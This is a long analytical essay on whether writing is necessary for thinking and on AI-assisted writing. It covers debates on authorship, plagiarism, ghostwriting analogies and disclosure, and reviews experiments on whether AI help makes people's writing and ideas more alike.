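Cruz accepts that writing helps people remember things and manage their own learning, but he doubts that it is the best way to learn to think. He calls the evidence for that belief "thin at best" and traces the belief to the writing-across-the-curriculum movement of the 1970s, which encouraged teachers of every subject to assign writing. He says colleges have other reasons to like essays, though none of them shows that essays produce the best thought. A professor can grade essays at any time, reread a page after losing concentration, and point to the text if a student disputes the grade.

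He draws support from Plato's *Phaedrus*, in which Socrates complains that written words can't answer questions or defend themselves, and that people gain real insight only by talking to one another. In the same dialogue, the god Theuth offers writing to King Thamus as an aid to memory and wisdom, and the king replies that it will weaken memory and make people seem wise when they aren't. Fourie points out in *Writing Is Not Thinking* that the king's warning survives because Plato wrote it down.

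Another argument comes from Cruz's own teaching. He works without a script, returns to ideas from two classes earlier, and makes new connections as his students respond. *Writing is Good (He Said Controversially)* (Taibbi, 2026) quotes Cruz as saying that if he could teach only by composing paragraphs, he wouldn't be sure he knew the material. A person who can write a good page about a subject but can't answer a simple question about it probably understands it less well than someone who can answer the question but can't write the page.

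Last spring Cruz let his students use AI on their final essays, under written guidelines, and then gave each a 45-minute oral exam. He asked them to explain their claims and pushed them to take the analysis further. He never suspected that AI had written a paper in the way professors worry about, because the students knew the ideas too well and could rework them on the spot. At least half were clearer and more reflective in the exam than in their papers.

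This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that writing was unnecessary. The students had all produced an essay before the exam, and some of their agility may have come from that work. They also presumably knew that Cruz would question them, which gave them a reason to learn whatever the AI had contributed. He had no comparison group, and he judged the results himself. The class better supports a more modest claim, that students who use AI can still understand their essays if they have to defend them.

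### Coyne's objections

Coyne says the lack of evidence Cruz complains of is only a lack of research. De Bruyckere (2026) argues more strongly, in *Does writing really help us think?*, that the research exists. Dozens of experiments on writing to learn, the use of writing to understand a subject, have found a modest benefit on average. De Bruyckere adds that they don't show writing to be better than discussion, so they don't refute Cruz's main claim, though they do show that he described the evidence incorrectly.

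Coyne disagrees with Socrates, pointing out that people can question and answer each other in writing, as he once did with the writer Adam Gopnik over whether there is truth in art. Because a published reply is permanent, its author has to think harder about it. This argument is right about letters and published debates, but it applies less well to the ordinary student essay, which one person reads once and nobody answers.

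Coyne also asks how anyone could give a 45-minute oral exam to 600 students. It would take 450 hours, or more than eleven weeks of full-time work for one examiner. Some teachers give shorter exams. The San Mateo Daily Journal reports that at Cornell University, one engineering professor and his teaching assistants question 70 students for 20 minutes each about their written problem sets, and no longer grade the written work. Another gives 180 students a four-minute mock interview each, which takes 12 hours in all. But four minutes may be too short to tell whether a student can extend an argument, and oral exams can be hard on shy or very anxious people. In *Who Is Left Out if We Stop Writing?*, McKenzie (2026) objects to Cruz partly on the ground that writing gives everyone a voice.

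Coyne thinks Cruz was naive to trust his students and should have run the essays through Pangram. But Cruz had allowed AI and wanted to know whether the students understood their papers, which a detector can't measure. If Pangram had flagged half the essays and the students had still defended them well, that would have strengthened his case.

Coyne's best evidence is his own experience. He has published more than 190 pieces in the popular press, and says that trying to explain something on paper has often shown him that he didn't understand it. Cruz could reply that a good question from a student has the same effect. Downes (2026), in *I'm a College Professor Too; I'll Take Joe Cruz's Bait*, sees less disagreement than either side does, because people in conversation also put words together. He suggests that anyone who wants to show that thinking doesn't need text should look outside universities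 and newspapers, which depend on text.

### One way to think among several

Mike Taylor, head of tech consulting at the media company Every, applies a similar argument to published work. *In Defense of AI Writing* (Entis, 2026) reports that AI drafted one of his most popular Every articles and most of the posts on his own blog. Taylor revises sections and changes the structure, but doesn't write most of the text. Entis presents Taylor's case under the heading "Writing isn't the only way to think", and adds that a person can have something worth saying without being a great writer, and vice versa.

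Taylor's position is strongest when the writer has done the thinking elsewhere. A consultant who has spent months getting a client's software to work has already tested her ideas more strictly than writing a paragraph would, so she may learn little more from drafting the article. But someone who has only read about the subject can use the same defence without having tested any ideas.

Fourie, an economic historian, tries to settle such cases by dividing writing into seven tasks, two of which matter most here. One is putting a clear idea into grammatical sentences, which an author can often hand over safely. The other is making a vague idea explicit enough to inspect, which Fourie thinks authors should do themselves. A researcher who writes English slowly can therefore set out her argument in rough notes and ask a model to turn them into good prose. But if she asks the model for an explanation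 before forming her own, she may only polish the most familiar one and overlook the document in her archive that doesn't fit it.

Fourie admits that the division between content and wording isn't clean. The economist Deirdre McCloskey has long argued that authors discover the details of an argument, and often its flaws, by writing it out, so nobody can separate the two. Fourie accepts this for original arguments on unsettled evidence, but thinks it matters much less for a routine description of methods.

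He then adds up what a piece of writing is worth:

W = Q + ωJ

Suppose a model's draft improves a text by 5 points but lowers its author's judgment afterwards by 2, and that we multiply the second number by how much anyone cares about that judgment. An editor who wants one good article may give it a weight of 0, so the draft is a gain of 5. A university might give it a weight of 4, which makes the draft a loss of 3. The security expert Bruce Schneier, whom Willison (2026) quotes, makes the same distinction when he calls his students' policy memos "gym tasks, not work tasks", because the students need the exercise even though the world doesn't need the memos. Taylor's readers don't have the same interest in what Taylor learns.

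### What each side should expect

Studying people who talk an idea through with others and then have a model write it up would be more informative than comparing people who draft alone with people who paste in a model's answer. That comparison can't settle the argument, because both sides expect a person who neither wrote the text nor discussed it to have trouble.

| What the person did | If drafting is essential | If conversation is enough |
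|---|---|---|
| Wrote the draft | Understands it and can defend it | The same |
| Talked it through, then used a model's draft | Can repeat the main points but struggles with a new objection | Does as well as the person who drafted |
| Only read a model's draft | Struggles | Struggles |

Asking a person to apply the argument to a case the text doesn't mention should show whether they understand it. If O'Sullivan is right, people who used a model's draft should find this harder, because they never found out which versions of the idea failed. Cruz should expect no such difference after a serious discussion. He might even expect people who talked the idea through to do better under questioning, since they have practised answering questions.

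The two sides disagree less about memory, because Cruz grants that writing helps with it. He could accept that people who drafted a text will remember more of its wording and detail. His view would be harder to defend if they also remembered the reasoning better than people who had argued it out aloud.

The timing of the test also matters. Cruz questioned his students about essays they had just finished, when even someone who had only studied a model's draft carefully might have done well. Fourie proposes testing authors later, without the tool, to see whether those who began with a model's draft judge as well as those who first tried on their own.

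## The case for borrowing, paraphrase and edited drafts

Defenders of AI-assisted writing argue that no text has ever come entirely from the person who signs it, though critics of machine drafts assume it should. Daniel Kodsi, editor of the Philosophers' Magazine, lists the help writers have always had, including teachers, editors, dictionaries, stock phrases and everything they have read, and calls AI "simply another such support". He thinks the point of most writing is to communicate, so whether a sentence is true or useful matters more than who first produced it. *Why Scholars and Students Should Write Their Own Sentences and Paragraphs* (2026) quotes his reasoning at length but disagrees with it.

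Other defenders emphasise the writer's judgement. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *If It's Good Writing, So What if They Used AI?* summarises an essay by Abi Awomosu, who asks whether a writer brought their own voice and could tell when the prose was flat. By that standard, someone who uses a model heavily and revises well can write better than someone who works alone and has nothing to say.

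### Imitation

In his letter *On Gathering Ideas*, the Roman philosopher Seneca advised writers to copy the bees, which visit many flowers and sort what they bring back. He knew that authorities disagreed about whether bees make honey or only collect it, but he wanted writers to blend their reading into something clearly different from its sources, even if a reader could still recognize them. He compared reading to food, which is a burden until it is digested, and said that undigested reading enters the memory without reaching the reason. He thought a writer could resemble an admired author as a child resembles a father, but not as a picture resembles its original.

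Quintilian, who taught rhetoric in Rome a generation later, thought people learned almost everything by imitation. Children copy the shapes of letters, and painters copy earlier painters. But in *Institutio Oratoria* (1920 translation) he says that imitation alone isn't enough, because if people had only imitated, they would still be sailing on rafts. Imitators also tend to pick up whatever is easiest to copy. Quintilian knew speakers who thought they sounded like Cicero because they ended their sentences with *esse videatur*, roughly "may seem to be". He was reluctant to let a student follow even the best author in everything, and recommended borrowing vigour from Caesar and precision from Pollio as well.

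Both men would probably have let a writer borrow from a model's draft, but neither would have been satisfied with the draft unchanged. Quintilian would also have wanted the writer to study other models.

### Patchwriting

Modern students who imitate their sources can get into trouble for it. In *A Plagiarism Pentimento* (1992), the writing scholar Rebecca Moore Howard gave the name patchwriting to the common habit of copying from a source, then deleting some words, changing the grammar or swapping in synonyms one at a time. For example, a textbook might contain the sentence "The relocation of bus stops imposes the greatest burden on pedestrians with limited mobility." A patchwriter turns this into "Moving bus stops places the biggest burden on walkers with limited mobility," which keeps eight of the source's 14 words. Santa Clara University's *Citation terminology* uses a definition of paraphrase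 that allows no more than 20% of the source's language, or two words here. "People who struggle to walk lose most when a council shifts where buses pick them up" would meet that limit.

Colleges have usually treated patchwriting as plagiarism, punishable at worst by expulsion. Howard (1995) argues in *Plagiarisms, Authorships, and the Academic Death Penalty* that it can be a useful stage in learning to write like members of an academic field, and that punishing it obstructs this learning. She cites Glynda Hull and Mike Rose's study of Tanya, a student whom teachers might have labelled remedial. Hull and Rose saw her patchwriting as progress, because everyone adopts other people's language to join a group.

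Howard also uses history to show that ideas about authorship change. Medieval writers gained authority by imitating their sources, and one historian would drop the word "plagiarism" for that period. The idea of the author as a lone creator gained ground with printing, copyright law and mass literacy. But Howard notes that the Roman poet Martial had already used the Latin word for "kidnapper" to describe people who stole words. Conventions can also differ within one society. Keith Miller, whom Howard cites, traces Martin Luther King's unattributed borrowings to Black folk preaching, in which preachers treated words as shared property.

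This history weakens the idea that borrowing is always dishonest, but Howard's argument about learning doesn't apply easily to AI. A student who swaps words and rearranges clauses has to look closely at how an expert built the sentence, while one who asks a model to reword it gets a better paraphrase without that close reading. The 20% test also becomes less useful to teachers, since a model can pass it for a student who hasn't understood the source.

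### AI as a medium

The publisher Tim O'Reilly (2026), in *Writing with AI*, goes further than Kodsi and calls AI a medium, like paint or photography. He argues that people will learn to make good work with it, just as early filmmakers learned to use close-ups instead of just pointing a camera at a stage. He is partly replying to the science fiction writer Ted Chiang, who says that art results from making many choices. Chiang roughly estimates that a writer makes about 10,000 choices in a 10,000-word story and about 100 in a 100-word prompt.

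O'Reilly answers that a photographer makes far fewer choices than a painter but can still make art. He adds that a prompt may draw on a lifetime of reading and thought, and that Bob Dylan claimed to have written "Blowin' in the Wind" in ten minutes. The comparison with Dylan is weak, because Dylan's ten minutes produced the words of the song. If two people with very different lives type the same prompt, the model receives the same input from both. The comparison with photography is better, and Chiang himself says that photographers gradually discovered how many choices a camera offered. They mainly disagree about whether writers will find as many in a language model.

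O'Reilly describes in unusual detail how he wrote the essay. He gave Claude a 300-word prompt and got back a 660-word draft that was mostly a cleaner version of what he had written. He then wrote an essay of about 3,000 words, of which Claude supplied perhaps 40 or 50, or less than 2%. Claude also suggested that he discuss Chiang. The essay is therefore a good example of AI as a research assistant, but it provides little evidence about AI as a writer of prose. An earlier essay, "Why AI Needs Us", is a better test of his claim. He named Claude as its author, then wrote in an afterword, "I am the author of this essay, though Claude wrote every word." He based this on an hours-long conversation in which he had drawn the essay out of Claude.

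The few words Claude contributed to the later essay included quotations from Baudelaire and from the painter Paul Delaroche, whom O'Reilly had never heard of. Downes (2026), in a comment also titled *Writing with AI*, objects that writers normally cite people they have already read, so nobody can tell what O'Reilly meant by quoting Delaroche. But authors have long taken quotations from friends and anthologies. O'Reilly did more than most of them by checking the Delaroche quotation, saying it was probably apocryphal, and telling readers how he had found it.

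In *The Write Stuff*, the technology writer M.G. Siegler compares writing with AI to having a robot run a marathon for you, because most of what he gets from writing comes from the process. O'Reilly instead compares it to riding an electric bicycle that helps only when the rider pedals, though he admits that an AI model also has a "no-pedal" mode. Siegler accepts AI for low-stakes email and talks aloud with it to draw out his ideas, so he objects mainly to letting it choose his words.

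O'Reilly sums up his position as "I judge the output, not the means used to produce it." But he does judge the means when he calls automating a personal message a kind of deception, and when he reacts badly to people sending him unedited AI text as their own. He apparently wants to ignore the means only when the writer has worked on the text and hasn't misled anyone.

### AI writing and AI outsourcing

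In *AI writing ≠ AI outsourcing* (November 2026), the philosopher Jimmy Alfonso Licon tried to say what that work must include. He imagines two worlds. In world A, a person types a couple of prompts and posts whatever the model returns. In world B, a person reads the sources, makes an outline, argues with the model over every sentence and proofreads the result. An AI detector would flag both posts, and Licon doesn't dispute that detectors are reliable. But he says only the person in world A has outsourced their thinking.

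The person in world B can explain and defend the post without AI, notices when the model's reasoning goes wrong, and understands the sources independently of the model's account of them. This is close to what Joe Cruz's students had to do in his oral exam. Licon also says he has learned a great deal from talking through his papers with colleagues. He argues that because people can think without writing, a detector's result can't show that an author didn't think.

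But readers have to decide whether to start a post before they can question its author. One commenter on another defence of AI writing notes that the technology "scales much better for the lazy writers than the earnest writers". Suppose five careful people each publish one AI-drafted post a week and five careless people each publish ten. Half the authors are careful, but a reader who skips every flagged post avoids 50 careless posts and misses five careful ones. Licon partly accepts this, saying it makes more sense to presume the worst on Reddit than on Substack. So a reader can reasonably skip a flagged post, but would need more evidence to accuse its author of not thinking.

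The comment was a response to *A Thoughtful Defense of AI Writing*, in which Michael Samoilov told LessWrong readers to reject prose for being bad and stop asking whether AI wrote it. Samoilov thinks models could write very well if people had more chances to select. One program, Loom, can offer a dozen or more continuations, each as short as a sentence, and the user picks one before going on. Choosing one of twelve equally likely drafts conveys about 3.6 bits of information, while choosing one of twelve equally likely versions of each sentence in a forty-sentence draft conveys about 143 bits.

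Yet Samoilov used no AI for the essay, not even for a title or a phrase, and says of AI writing, "I handle it like poison." In the comments, Samoilov says that readers and writers both need to develop and trust their own taste, which for a writer means keeping AI out of the draft. The position is consistent, since a person can enjoy restaurant meals and still insist on learning to cook. But it creates a practical problem for the defence, because Samoilov expects good AI prose only from people with the taste to select it, and thinks they should develop that taste by writing without AI.

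Several commenters replied that they read posts to find out how the author thinks, which is roughly consistent with the testimony argument. Samoilov then distinguished reading to learn an idea from reading to judge its author, and admitted that people read most blog posts to judge the author. The defence works better for readers who only want the idea.

### Ghostwriters, editors, translators and vows

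Defenders often compare a model to a human helper people already accept. How well each comparison holds up depends on who chose the claims, who can answer for them, whether the reader is misled, and how many people the helper serves.

| Helper | Who chooses the claims | Who can answer for them | Is the reader misled? | Clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghostwriter | Mostly the client | The client and the ghostwriter | Sometimes | A few |
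| Editor | The author | The author | Rarely | Dozens |
| Translator | The original author | The author, and the translator for accuracy | No, if it is labelled | Dozens |
| Sample vows | Whoever wrote the sample | The person who makes the promise | Only if the partner thinks they are original | Thousands |
| AI assistant | The user, the model or both | The user, if they understand the text | Often, without disclosure | Over a billion |

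People have been uneasy about ghostwriting for more than a century. Anderson (2026), in *What if I told you the 'AI slop' debate*, found the term in a 1908 Nebraska newspaper story about someone who earned $5,000 for helping a society woman write a book. A client usually supplies the story and owns the result, but some clients won't take responsibility for it. The American politician Kristi Noem blamed her ghostwriter when her memoir said she had met Kim Jong Un, and the physician David Agus blamed his for plagiarised passages in his science books. A ghostwriter signs a warranty that the text is original and can explain where a claim came from. Someone who writes with a model has nobody to share responsibility with, so they have more reason to check the text.

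Anderson also describes a 19th-century sculptor who went to court to deny that an assistant had made his works. The judge said that an artist could honestly accept some mechanical help, but only up to a point, and had the sculptor make a bust on the spot. Licon's test, in which the author explains a post without AI, is similar, but it tests understanding and wouldn't show whether the author could have written the prose.

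Comparing a model to an editor makes sense when the writer gives it a finished draft. Someone who asks a model for a draft and then improves it is doing the editor's job, while the model does the author's. O'Reilly mentions Max Perkins and Ted Sorensen together as famous helpers, but Perkins edited novels that Fitzgerald and Hemingway had written, while Sorensen drafted speeches for John F. Kennedy.

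Kodsi extends the comparison to research, where assistants, editors and reviewers already shape papers. *Why Scholars and Students Should Write Their Own Sentences and Paragraphs* replies that academics publish mainly to expose their results to criticism, and that someone must be ready to respond and correct the method. Its author, who coaches academic writers, adds that researchers caught in scandals often blame their assistants and co-authors. This is a good reason to insist that researchers understand their papers, but it is less clear that they must write every sentence, since a scientist who ran the experiment can explain it whoever wrote the methods section.

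Translation is the easiest comparison to accept, because the claims are already in a complete original and anyone who knows both languages can check the translation against it. A commenter who dismisses most AI text makes an exception for translation, reasoning that its value depends almost entirely on the original. The exception doesn't cover four pages of English generated from three notes in Portuguese, because most of that text has no original.

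Wedding vows are unusual because the speaker can answer for the promise no matter who wrote it. The Harvard philosopher Quinn White says in *Here Comes the Bride, With AI-Generated Wedding Vows*, "What makes it mine to say is that I say it." White adds that sameness isn't always bad in a ritual, where couples deliberately repeat what millions have said before. But many vows also contain stories and praise, which a model can make up. A partner who spent hours writing vows may also feel cheated to learn that the other's took a few minutes. Couples who use the traditional vows avoid this problem because everyone recognises the words.

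### Plagiarism, undisclosed help and legitimate use

Plagiarism means presenting another person's words or ideas as one's own. It denies the original author credit and misleads readers about the source. Agus's books contained plagiarism even though his ghostwriter was paid, because the copied passages came from other writers who hadn't agreed to their use.

Undisclosed help with writing isn't necessarily theft. In *Not (Entirely) in Their Own Words*, Cary Moskovitz writes about "textual gifts", wording that one person freely gives another, and argues that colleges need better guidance on them. A colleague who suggests a sentence over lunch has no reason to complain when it appears in print, but a reader may if they judged the writer by work the writer didn't do. For example, a teacher grades an essay to find out what the student can do, so a gift of three paragraphs misleads her, whether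 it came from a friend or a model.

Help is legitimate when the writer can answer for the text and readers aren't wrong about anything they rely on. Nobody needs to know that a program corrected the spelling in a tenancy guide, but the same correction would be cheating in a dictation test.

Institutions draw the line in different places. Anderson reports that many universities allow AI but require people to check its accuracy and disclose its use, while the University of Southern California forbids people to present AI-generated content as their own. A writer at the technology magazine Wired told O'Reilly, in an interview that Siegler quotes, that the magazine doesn't let its writers use AI for their prose. The science fiction magazine Clarkesworld temporarily stopped taking submissions after a flood of machine-written stories. Its later rule, which Mouser quotes, excludes stories that AI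 tools wrote, developed or assisted. That would exclude a story whose writer asked a model for one plot idea. The editors don't have to judge how much help is too much, but they still have to find out whether a writer used AI.

*Why you should almost never use AI to write anything* calls unlabelled AI text rude and misleading, even when a person has edited it. Some writers therefore name the model, as O'Reilly did in his earlier essay and as Stafiniak (2026) did in *In Defense of Writing With an LLM*, which lists Claude as co-author. Disclosure tells readers who wrote the text, but it doesn't make up for a lack of care in the message. In February 2023 Vanderbilt University emailed its students about a fatal shooting at another university, with a note in tiny type that the text came from ChatGPT. Nobody who read to the end was misled, but students were angry that the university hadn't reflected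 on the deaths itself, and it apologised.

### Writers who can't pay for help

Wealthy people have long been able to buy better prose. According to Anderson, leading ghostwriters charge mid-six-figure fees, and Prince Harry's ghostwriter reportedly received a $1 million advance. A chatbot offers some of the same help for little or no money. *In Defense of AI Writing From a Writer Who Doesn't AI-Write* (Romero, 2023) makes an early version of this argument against elitism.

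People who write in a second language may gain more. Many journals expect fluent English, and a researcher without a grant may have to beg a colleague to correct a paper. *The Ethics and Aesthetics of Writing in the Age of AI* (Contesi and Connolly, 2024) reports that in philosophy, non-native speakers wrote only about 5% of the 500 works cited most by articles in four leading journals between 1993 and 2013. It also reports that native speakers hold 93% of the seats on the editorial boards of ten leading journals.

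These figures suggest a serious barrier, but they don't show how much of it is due to prose. Philosophers in English-speaking countries also have better access to the departments and contacts that get work noticed, which a model can't provide. The improved cover letters in *Labor market signals* didn't lead to more interviews, so better prose doesn't always bring better opportunities.

A model's edits can also remove the voice of someone writing in a second language. Suppose a Brazilian nurse writes in a report, "The patient is tired of being brave," and a model changes this to "The patient is experiencing emotional fatigue." A native speaker might prefer the original and restore it, but the nurse may assume that the model's version is better English and may not write such a sentence again. Awomosu's test depends on noticing flat prose, which is hardest in a language one is still learning,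 so the writers who benefit most from a model's help may be the least able to tell when it has changed too much.

The nurse should still have AI help, because she needs people to read her report. A rule against AI would leave her with fewer readers while native speakers kept their advantage. She could ask the model to correct only her mistakes and explain each change. She would then keep more of her own phrasing and might learn something, as she would from a good human editor.

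### One helper for everyone

A careful user can choose the claims, answer for them and tell readers about the help, but can't stop the same few assistants from helping everyone else. This is the biggest difference between a model and a ghostwriter or editor, who works with a limited number of people and has habits that others in the job don't share.

A simple calculation shows why this could matter. Suppose writers' scores for formality have a variance of 4, and so do the levels of formality that editors prefer. Each writer gets an editor at random, and each editor moves the text halfway towards their own preference. The variance of the edited texts is then

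(variance of writers + variance of helpers) / 4

which gives 8 divided by 4, or 2. If one assistant edits everyone and always pulls towards the same level, the variance of helpers is 0 and the result is 1. Human editors reduce the variety too, but in this example a single assistant leaves half as much of it. The difference would be larger if writers chose editors who suited them, and smaller if the assistant adapted to each user.

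Some older aids also serve millions of people. Newspapers adopt style guides so that their reporters will write alike, and greeting card companies print the same verse on thousands of cards. But a reporter with a style guide still writes the story, and everybody knows that the sender of a card didn't write the verse. Quintilian's speakers are a closer parallel, since many of them copied one admired author and ended up with the same phrase, though they could hear it in one another's speeches. The bride in the Wired article who asked ChatGPT for vows got "I love you more than words can say", and the draft prompted her to write her own. If she had used the line, her partner would have heard it once, and only someone who conducts many weddings would be likely to notice how often it came up.

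## Whether writers converge in experiments

If one assistant pulled everyone's text halfway towards the same level of formality, much of the variety between writers would disappear. But writers can ignore an assistant, overrule it or use it only to look things up. Experiments have tested how far writers follow it, and the results depend partly on whether the model supplies the next sentence, an idea or a whole draft.

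### Suggested sentences

Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, hired 38 native English speakers with experience of writing or copy-editing. In each session, a writer produced three essays of about 300 words on questions such as what students most need to learn at school. They wrote one alone, one with GPT-3, a base model trained only to predict text, and one with InstructGPT, which also had preference tuning. Writers could press tab to see five possible continuations, then accept one, edit it or reject them all. The experiment produced 100 essays of each kind, and each model supplied about a third of the characters in the essays it helped with.

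Padmakumar and He scored each essay d by its average similarity to the other essays on the same topic:

hom(d) = (sum of sim(d, d′) over the other essays d′) / (n − 1)

With ten essays on a topic, each score is the average of nine comparisons. The average score for summaries of the essays' main points was 0.154 for writers working alone, 0.158 with GPT-3 and 0.166 with InstructGPT. Only the InstructGPT essays were significantly more alike than the unaided ones. They also shared more phrases. The proportion of five-word sequences that repeated an earlier one rose from 0.9% to 2.3%.

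These changes are small, and they came from the text the model inserted. What people typed themselves was as varied as before. Writers took as much text from GPT-3 as from InstructGPT, so sharing a model wasn't enough to make their essays converge. This suggests that preference tuning caused the convergence, although the two models may have differed in other ways. OpenAI has since replaced both models, but today's assistants also go through preference tuning, so the InstructGPT result is more relevant to them.

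A rough calculation shows why a model can supply a large part of each essay and still have a small effect. Take one point at random from each of two essays. If the model supplied a share p of the points in both, the chance that both points came from it is p². Suppose two of the model's points match 30% of the time and any other two points match 10% of the time. The overall chance of a match is then

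10% + 20% × p²

In the experiment, the models supplied about 40% of the main points in a typical essay, which would raise the chance of a match from 10% to 13.2%. Taking only 10% of the points from the model would raise it to 10.2%, and taking 80% would raise it to 22.8%. The matching rates are invented, and the formula assumes that the model doesn't influence the points people think of themselves. If that assumption holds, light use should reduce a group's variety very little, while heavy use should reduce it a lot.

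### Story ideas

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) studied the effect of getting ideas from AI, rather than wording. They asked 293 people in Britain to write an eight-sentence adventure story for teenagers and young adults, set at sea, in the jungle or on another planet. About a third worked alone. The rest could ask GPT-4 for a three-sentence idea, either once or up to five times, but couldn't paste it into their story or write their own prompt. Nearly nine in ten of them asked for at least one idea.

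Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers had access to GPT-4. Stories by writers who could request five ideas scored 8.1% higher than unaided stories for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness, which meant suitability for the audience and prospects of publication. Access to one idea raised these scores by 5.4% and 3.7%. Writers who had done badly on an earlier creativity test, which asked them to name ten words as different from one another as possible, benefited most. With five ideas available, their stories were rated up to 26.6% higher for how well written they were, while the most creative writers gained little.

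The stories also became more alike. On a scale from 0 to 100, the similarity between a story and the average of the others in its group rose by 0.87 points with one idea and 0.72 with five. The unaided stories' scores spanned only 8.1 points, so these increases are about 11% and 9% of that range. Since the writers typed every word themselves, they probably converged more in plot than in prose.

The design may have made convergence more likely, because everyone writing about the sea sent GPT-4 the same one-line prompt. A retired fisherman who could have described his old boat in the prompt might have received a different idea. Doshi and Hauser also suspect that a three-sentence idea would have less influence on a longer story. But in *The Hidden Cost of AI-Assisted Creativity*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, they and their co-authors have since reported that AI help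 improved single pieces and narrowed the overall range in several other settings, including caption contests and collaborative storytelling.

### Indian and American writers

Writers can also converge on the habits of one group among them. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write four short texts in English. Three were about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and the fourth was an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. As they typed, 65 of the participants saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o. They could accept a suggestion with the tab key but, as with email autocomplete, couldn't instruct the model.

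The most common suggestions included pizza and sushi for food and Christmas for festivals. On average, suggested text made up 53% of the Indians' essays and 42% of the Americans'. The Indians also altered suggestions in slightly more of their tasks, perhaps because the suggestions suited them less. Essays became more alike within each country, and Indian essays became more like American ones.

Some of this convergence was in subject rather than style. The researchers measured similarity with embeddings of content, so an Indian who accepted a suggestion of Christmas in place of Diwali would have scored as more similar to the Americans even with no change in style. Their own reading of the essays is better evidence for the claim about style, because they found Indians describing Indian food and festivals as a Westerner might. In an invented example, a woman writing alone might say that nobody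 makes dal like her grandmother. With suggestions, she might leave out her grandmother and explain that dal is a flavourful lentil dish popular across India, which would be useful to a foreigner.

In the researchers' trials, the model made Indian suggestions once the text gave it an Indian context, so a person who had already typed "Diwali" would get different help from one who paused after "My favourite festival is". The experiment was small, with only 24 Indians in the group without suggestions. The recruitment platform operates mainly in the West, so its Indian members may know American culture better than most Indians do, and people who know it less well might have reacted differently.

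### When people choose how much to use

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues asked 100 native English speakers in the United States to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. Forty-five had no model. The other 55 had a chat window with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, and could use it however they liked.

The researchers classed 28 of the 55 as light users, who said the model had generated less than 40% of their text and whose chat records supported this. These included 12 people who declined to use the model for the essay at all. The other 27 were heavy users, some of whom had the model write the essay. The researchers chose this division after a pilot with eight people and before they analysed the results.

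The share of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher among heavy users than in the group without a model. This increase is relative, so if 30% of the unaided essays had been neutral, for example, about 51% of the heavy users' essays would have been. Heavy users' essays also contained half as many pronouns, a third more adjectives, and more appeals to statistics and expert opinion. On a map of the essays' meanings, the heavy users' essays formed a tight cluster apart from the others, while the light users' essays were scattered among those that people had written alone. The software that drew the map can exaggerate clusters, so the map is only rough evidence of how much variety the group lost.

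Heavy users described their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice than the control group described theirs. Yet they were about as satisfied with their essays and reported struggling just as much to write them. People may therefore notice that a text doesn't sound like them and still not mind, at least when strangers are paying them to write an essay.

The finding about neutral essays is harder to interpret. GPT-4o decided which essays took a side, and "up to a point" is a reasonable answer to whether money leads to happiness. The experiment assigned access to the model at random, but participants chose how heavily to use it. Those without a firm opinion may have been more inclined to let the model write, and they might have written neutral essays anyway.

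Suppose each group has 100 people, 30 of whom have no opinion and will write a neutral essay with or without a model. In the group with access, 50 people become heavy users, including 25 of the 30 without an opinion.

| | People | Neutral essays | Share neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Light users | 50 | 5 | 10% |
| Heavy users | 50 | 25 | 50% |
| Everyone with access | 100 | 30 | 30% |

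The model has changed nobody's essay in this example, yet the share of neutral essays is 67% higher among heavy users than in the group without a model, almost exactly the increase in the real experiment. Researchers can avoid this mistake by comparing everyone who had access with everyone who didn't, as in the last row, because chance alone decided who was in each group. Doshi and Hauser did this, counting writers who never asked for an idea together with those who did. The drawback is that including people who barely used the model dilutes any effect on those who relied on it.

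The model probably caused some of the neutrality, since assistants often give balanced answers to questions of opinion, but the experiment can't show how much. Self-selection is a weaker explanation for the loss of voice, because someone who lets a model generate much of an essay has an obvious reason to feel that it doesn't sound like them. Self-selection could explain the satisfaction, though, because people who care most about their own voice may have chosen to write for themselves.

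### An experiment without convergence

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found no convergence. In a supervised session, 211 American undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to read about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words. Some were allowed to use any AI tool, and about 70% of them did. A detector classed 6.6% of the text as AI-generated in the group not allowed to use AI, and 22.2 percentage points more in the other group. But the average similarity between essays was 0.788 in the first group and 0.003 higher in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The essays' length, readability and range of vocabulary didn't differ significantly either.

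Contractor and Reyes suggest that essay questions leave room for many good answers, so students had less reason to settle on the same one. But Padmakumar and He also set open questions, and found a small effect. The way students used AI may matter more, since more of them asked it to explain concepts than to draft their essays. If about 29% of the text in the AI group was machine-written, two passages from different essays would both be machine-written only about 8% of the time.

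The essays were also very similar to begin with. Everyone assigned to carbon capture had a link to the same introductory reading and had to cover much of the same technical material, so there was less variety for a model to remove. A class assignment may therefore be a poor place to look for lost variety, but it is a common kind of writing. The result is a reason not to assume that access to AI always makes a group's texts more alike.

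### The pooled evidence

De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 61 results from 19 studies that compared people working with and without generative AI. A later conference paper on the same research, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), gives the average effect as d = 0.334, which means that texts or ideas produced with AI were more similar to others in their group by about a third of a standard deviation. If the similarity scores follow a normal curve, the average text or idea from an AI user would score higher than about 63% of unaided ones, compared with 50% if AI had no effect. De Rooij and Biskjaer call the effect small, and found no sign that it arose because journals prefer to publish positive results.

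The size of the effect depends on the kind of task. Dolan (2026) reports in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* that the effect was strongest when people had to think of ideas within limits, such as ways to improve public transport. It was weaker in very open tasks, such as listing creative uses for a paperclip. There was no strong evidence that the effect differed between those open tasks, writing and visual art.

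The average effect concerns ideas much more than style. De Rooij and Biskjaer define homogenisation as reduced diversity of meanings, and the studies they combine mostly used semantic measures or asked experts to judge how varied the meanings were. Some studies analysed complete stories and essays, whose wording may have influenced the scores a little, but the average doesn't measure how far writers converge on a model's default style.

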